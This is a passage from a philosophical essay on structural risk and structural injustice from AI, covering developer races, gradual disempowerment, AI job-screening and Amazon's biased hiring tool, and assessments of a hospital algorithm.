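Some dangers of AI would leave almost nobody better off. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe criticized the common division of AI's dangers into accidents and misuse. They added *structural risk*, which comes from the ways AI changes the situations in which people and states make decisions, and from the pressures on those who develop it. For example, AI might make it possible to track nuclear-armed submarines. A government that could no longer hide its submarines might fear losing them in a surprise attack, which would give it a reason to strike first in a crisis. A war could then start without any AI system failing or anyone misusing one.

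Competition between developers can also create structural risk. Suppose ten companies each release a model after hurried testing because waiting would let a rival get ahead. If each release has an independent 1% chance of causing a global catastrophe, the total chance is almost 10%. Each company may prefer that all ten test properly, but none can bring that about alone.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, describes how humanity could gradually lose its influence over the future without any AI system seizing power. States, markets and cultures serve people's interests partly because they depend on people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. People could still vote and protest, but a government that got most of its revenue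 from taxing AI companies could more easily ignore them. Each step might make sense to whoever took it, because a company that kept its human staff would lose business to one that replaced them with AI.

All this relies on the same kind of structural explanation as Sandy's case. But Young's definition of injustice also requires that the process give some people power or opportunities while threatening others. If everyone lost control of the future equally, including the owners of the AI companies, that would be a catastrophe but not a structural injustice among people alive at the time. Calling it unjust would add little to the case for preventing it.

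In practice, the losses would be unequal. If AI replaced a million call-centre workers in the Philippines, their government would lose the taxes on their wages, while the profits and most of the taxes on those profits might go to the United States. Filipinos would then face deprivation as a result of the same process that enriched other people, which fits Young's definition well, even if American workers came under threat ten years later. There could also be an injustice between generations if people today enjoyed cheap services and left their children with no say in how the world is run.

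Companies that rush AI development may be acting unjustly even if no catastrophe happens. Their executives face the same danger as everyone else, but they also share in the profits and decide how much testing is enough. Most people face the danger without any say in that decision. This is a form of domination, and under Young's definition a threat can be enough for structural injustice. Structural risk is still the better starting point for estimating how likely a disaster is, because the probability doesn't depend on who profits.

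### Whether "structure" explains too much

If exclusive hiring, unchecked diagnoses and the arms race between AI companies all have structural causes, the word "structural" may be too broad to explain much about any of them. The philosopher Kirun Sankaran, who later surveyed the concept in *Structural Injustice as an Analytical Tool* (2021), made a related complaint in *What's New in the New Ideology Critique?* (2020). Haslanger and others argue that bad social practices persist largely because of the shared meanings behind them. Sankaran replies that people often keep to a practice they know is bad because the first person to abandon it would be worse off. In his view, an adequate theory has to include these strategic obstacles, but including them repeats what social scientists already knew.

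Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people compete for 100 jobs, and each sends 20 applications. Each employer gets 200, which take ten hours to read at three minutes apiece. Then chatbots make applications easy to write, and everyone sends 200. Each employer now gets 2,000 and buys a screening model to avoid a hundred hours of reading. There are still only 100 jobs. An applicant who went back to sending 20 would fall behind the rest, and an employer who gave up the model would have to read all 2,000 applications. Saying that applicants suffer from "the structure of the labour market" is true but nearly useless. Describing the incentives helps identify a remedy, such as limiting how many applications each person can send through a shared site.

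Structural explanation can easily include such incentives, so this is more a reason to do it properly than to abandon it. The incentives alone also don't show who has been wronged. The extra applications waste everybody's time, but they become a matter of justice if the screening models then shut out the same older applicants everywhere. Sankaran, who with Monaghan defended the idea of structural injustice against Estlund's demand that there be culprits, would probably accept some of this.

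A vague appeal to structure can also help a company obscure its own responsibility. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had built an experimental hiring tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The model had learned from ten years of applications, most of them from men. Amazon chose those CVs as training data and was free to stop using the tool, which it did. Saying only that the model reflected a male-dominated industry would have been true, but it would have left out those decisions. In its court filings, Workday points to hundreds of separate employers instead of to society, but the effect is similar because each additional contributor makes Workday's own part look smaller.

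Young does not let companies use structural injustice as an excuse, because she keeps the liability model. A simple precaution is to ask first what the company knew, what it could have changed and what the change would have cost, and only then to discuss society's role. Amazon could be held responsible for its choice of training data even if it could do little about how few women applied.

Himmelreich and Lim defend the concept by comparing it with two common ways of assessing AI, which they think miss more than it does. One is to weigh a system's harms against its benefits. In the simplified hospital example, the second patient was as ill as the first but didn't get into the programme. If the hospital had no programme before, she is no worse off and the first patient is better off, so the benefits seem to outweigh the harms. An assessor could instead compare her outcome with what she would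 have received under a fair programme, but that already requires a view of justice.

The other approach is to check a system against a list of values, such as fairness, accuracy and human oversight. The real hospital algorithm could have passed because it did not use race, it predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients, and doctors reviewed many of the cases. Nothing on the list would have led an assessor to ask why spending differed between equally sick Black and White patients, which is where a structural explanation starts.

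Himmelreich and Lim are right about the hospital, although a careful analyst of harms and benefits who measured illness directly could have found the same fault. Their comparison is less persuasive for dangers that have little to do with social position. To prevent the Therac-25 overdoses, an engineer needed to list the ways the machine could hurt a patient and test for each, and knowing which patients were poor would not have helped.
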